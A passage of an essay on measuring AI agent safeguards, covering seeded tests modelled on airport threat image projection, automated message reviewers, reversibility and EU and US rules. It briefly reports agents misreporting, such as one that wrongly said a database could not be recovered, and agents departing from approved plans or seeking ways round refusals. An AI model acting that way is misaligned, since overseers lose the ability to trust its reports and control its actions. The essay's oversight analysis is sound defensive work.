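where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

Even with this score, an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. An operator needs the frequency and severity of violations reported separately, and the paper's list of measures includes both.

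Separate rates take many test cases. To estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.05² ≈ 217

examples of that kind of action. Anthropic had 52 cases of overreach. Ten kinds of action would require more than 2,000 examples, and somebody has to label them.

Vendors may also tune a safeguard to the published test, so it helps if an outsider keeps some test cases private. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An update can therefore improve a safeguard on average while removing protection that an operator relied on.

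Even a carefully measured rate for "data sharing" may not hold for a law firm's client files if the test cases came from software projects.

### Seeded tests and the fake bombs in airport luggage

Organisations can measure how well a safeguard performs on their own work by planting harmless examples of what it should catch. Airports have long tested luggage screeners this way. A method called threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, they check the bag again without the fake image. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a fake.

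Airports use these images to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and most screeners hardly ever see a real bomb.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how planted displays affect alertness by having students search letters for a rare target. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Adding planted displays with feedback helped them find more of the Ts in ordinary displays, without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

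When students looked for both Ts and Os but the planted displays contained only one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. A company that plants only fake deletions might therefore make people more alert to deletions but not to data leaks.

Becker and colleagues think planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets, rather than by giving them feedback. In their first experiment, one in six displays was planted. One fake approval prompt a month would probably not keep anyone alert, although it could still contribute to a measurement. Finding letters is also much simpler than judging an agent's commands.

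For measurement, the best evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. It took roughly 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

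*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 400 images, 0.7 therefore becomes about 0.9. At one planted prompt a month, collecting 100 results for one user would take more than eight years. Seeded tests are much better suited to measuring an automated reviewer, which can judge thousands of cases in a day, or the average performance of a large group of users.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

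Some fakes are easier to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images that placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% for those that placed one in a bag.

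The flaws made only a small difference to the scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 screeners and found that threats were easier to detect when they lined up badly with surrounding objects. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Fake attacks on an AI agent could be much less realistic than these X-ray images, for example if every planted email goes to an address containing the word "attacker".

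Who runs the tests also matters. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, examined how the Transportation Security Administration tests its screeners. Up to 14% of airports sent headquarters no results from planted-image tests in one year, and headquarters had no process for checking that every airport had done so. GAO later recorded that the agency had carried out GAO's recommendation on the missing data.

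The agency also ran covert tests organised by local staff. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of ten airports told GAO it was hard to find testers the screeners would not recognise. A team that plants tests for its own agent may get similarly inflated results.

Planted cases can also lead people to overlook real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no planted image. An operator who has seen twenty fake attacks might likewise dismiss a real one as another test. The airport data covered only misses. To measure false alarms, a tester also has to include harmless cases and count how many the safeguard blocks.

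### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent can ask a person to approve a plan instead of each command, then ask again only if it needs to do something outside the plan. This gives people more context and fewer interruptions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts, which at least suggests that they don't approve plans automatically.

But people also trust plausible plans that fail, as He and colleagues found, and an agent may not follow the plan it presented. A user's approval of a plan is more useful if ordinary code enforces it. For example, if the user approves a plan to send a report to three named people, the program can block every other recipient, which turns the plan into a short standing rule. Checking the plan takes longer than answering one prompt, and one unnoticed mistake can affect many actions.

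A larger decision also saves effort only if it removes later ones, which most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote did not.

Refusals can also be broader. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing between "you may not read my passwords file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". The second would stop an agent from looking for another way in, though a model would probably have to judge which actions it covers. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have clicked "allow" because they were tired or in a hurry.

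### Clear reversibility

Misjudging a safeguard does less harm if people can undo the action. Designers can move files to a bin instead of erasing them, keep earlier versions, or delay an email for ten minutes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts also show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. Their participants already considered whether actions could be undone; one was cautious about deletions and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

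Information about whether recovery is possible has to come from a test, since an agent may be wrong about it. Jason Lemkin's agent wrongly reported that a database could not be recovered, and it would be worse for an agent to wrongly report that one could.

People should also be able to undo permissions. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork could not revoke its access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when users returned to them.

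Backups and delays take up storage and time, and they work only if somebody notices the problem while it can still be undone. Once a stranger has read a confidential message, the disclosure can't be reversed. An operator who knows that most actions are reversible may also give the agent riskier work, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### An email agent with three safeguards

Suppose Fay administers an agent that handles a company's customer email. The agent has a hard ban on permanent deletion, an automated reviewer for outgoing messages, and a monthly seeded test of the reviewer.

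The mail server enforces the ban by denying the agent's account permission to erase messages. So Fay can predict that the agent won't erase mail directly, even if it loses an instruction as Summer Yue's agent did. She can confirm this by logging in with the agent's account and trying to erase a test message.

The agent can still move mail to the bin, though, and the bin empties itself after 30 days, so a message it moves there today will disappear next month without anyone breaking the rule. Fay can't tell this from the words "no permanent deletion" alone, but if she knows how the bin works, she can work it out and turn off automatic emptying.

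Fay can't tell from the ban what the agent will send. The reviewer's written criteria describe what it should block, but not how often it fails. So each month a colleague from another team gives the reviewer 60 dangerous messages of three kinds, mixed with 200 harmless ones. Approved messages go to a dummy server, so nothing leaves the company. Before seeing the results, Fay writes down how many mistakes she expects.

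| Planted messages | Mistakes Fay expected | Actual mistakes | Plausible error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to the wrong recipient | 1 missed | 0 missed | 0% to 17% |
| 20 with a confidential attachment | 1 missed | 1 missed | 0% to 25% |
| 20 promising an unauthorised refund | 1 missed | 7 missed | 15% to 59% |
| 200 harmless | 4 blocked | 10 blocked | 2% to 9% |

One month is enough to show that the reviewer is weak on refunds, where Fay overestimated it by 30 percentage points, but not whether it handles wrong recipients better than attachments. Six months without a missed wrong recipient would lower the upper limit on the miss rate for those errors from 17% to about 3%, but only if the vendor had not changed the reviewer in the meantime.

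Fay could now add a rule that sends any message containing the word "refund" to a person. If 25 of the week's 500 messages contain it, somebody has to read only those 25. It is easy to predict what the rule will do, including that it will miss "we'll give you your money back". Next month's test should include some messages worded like that.

### What users, administrators and managers need

People with different responsibilities need different information, so these results would be of little use to a customer service worker who has ten seconds to decide whether a message should go out.

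| Person | Decision | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to send this message | The recipient, the attachments, any promise it contains, and how long there is to cancel it |
| Administrator | Which rules to set and which messages to refer to a person | The combined effect of the rules, previews, error rates by kind of message, and recent changes to the reviewer |
| Accountable manager | Whether to keep using the agent, and for what | Which harms the fixed limits prevent, error rates for the rest, who ran the tests, and which failures nobody has fixed |

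Airport screening divides information in a similar way. Screeners get immediate feedback on each planted image, airport directors review their staff's scores every month, and headquarters uses the results to replace images that are too easy. But GAO found that headquarters had not systematically analysed the results for national trends, so a weakness common to many airports could have gone unnoticed.

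Information can also lose its value as it moves up an organisation. Fay's reviewer missed 8 of 60 dangerous messages, or 13%. A manager who sees only that figure would have no reason to worry about refunds in particular. Reporting three numbers instead of one would help, but a longer report might not, since managers may not read it.

### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that ranks the CVs in an inbox would probably count as high-risk, while one that only tidies the inbox usually would not.

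Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

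These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status clearly and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't apply to office agents, but it addresses the same problem in a setting where mistakes can kill people.

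An opaque but well-measured safeguard could probably satisfy much of both texts. Article 13 requires the kind of information that a good test produces, and Article 14 refers to a system's capacities and limitations, which an overseer can know without knowing how the system reaches each decision. The American requirement concerns the interface, so a weapon could contain an opaque model and still have controls that its operators understand.

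Measurements alone would not be enough, though. Under Article 14, people are also expected to interpret the system's output and notice when something has gone wrong, and a miss rate of 5% doesn't help them decide whether a particular verdict is wrong. A reviewer that points to evidence, such as the message in which a user approved a deletion, would more plausibly meet these expectations than one that gives only a verdict. Regulators and courts may also read "understand" more strictly than this.

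A readable interface does not guarantee understanding either, as the operators at Three Mile Island found with the valve light. Neither text sets a minimum for how well an overseer must understand a system. A company could submit its overseers' predictions as evidence, along with its seeded test results. Fay's first set of predictions would have shown that she understood how the reviewer handled attachments but not how it handled refunds.
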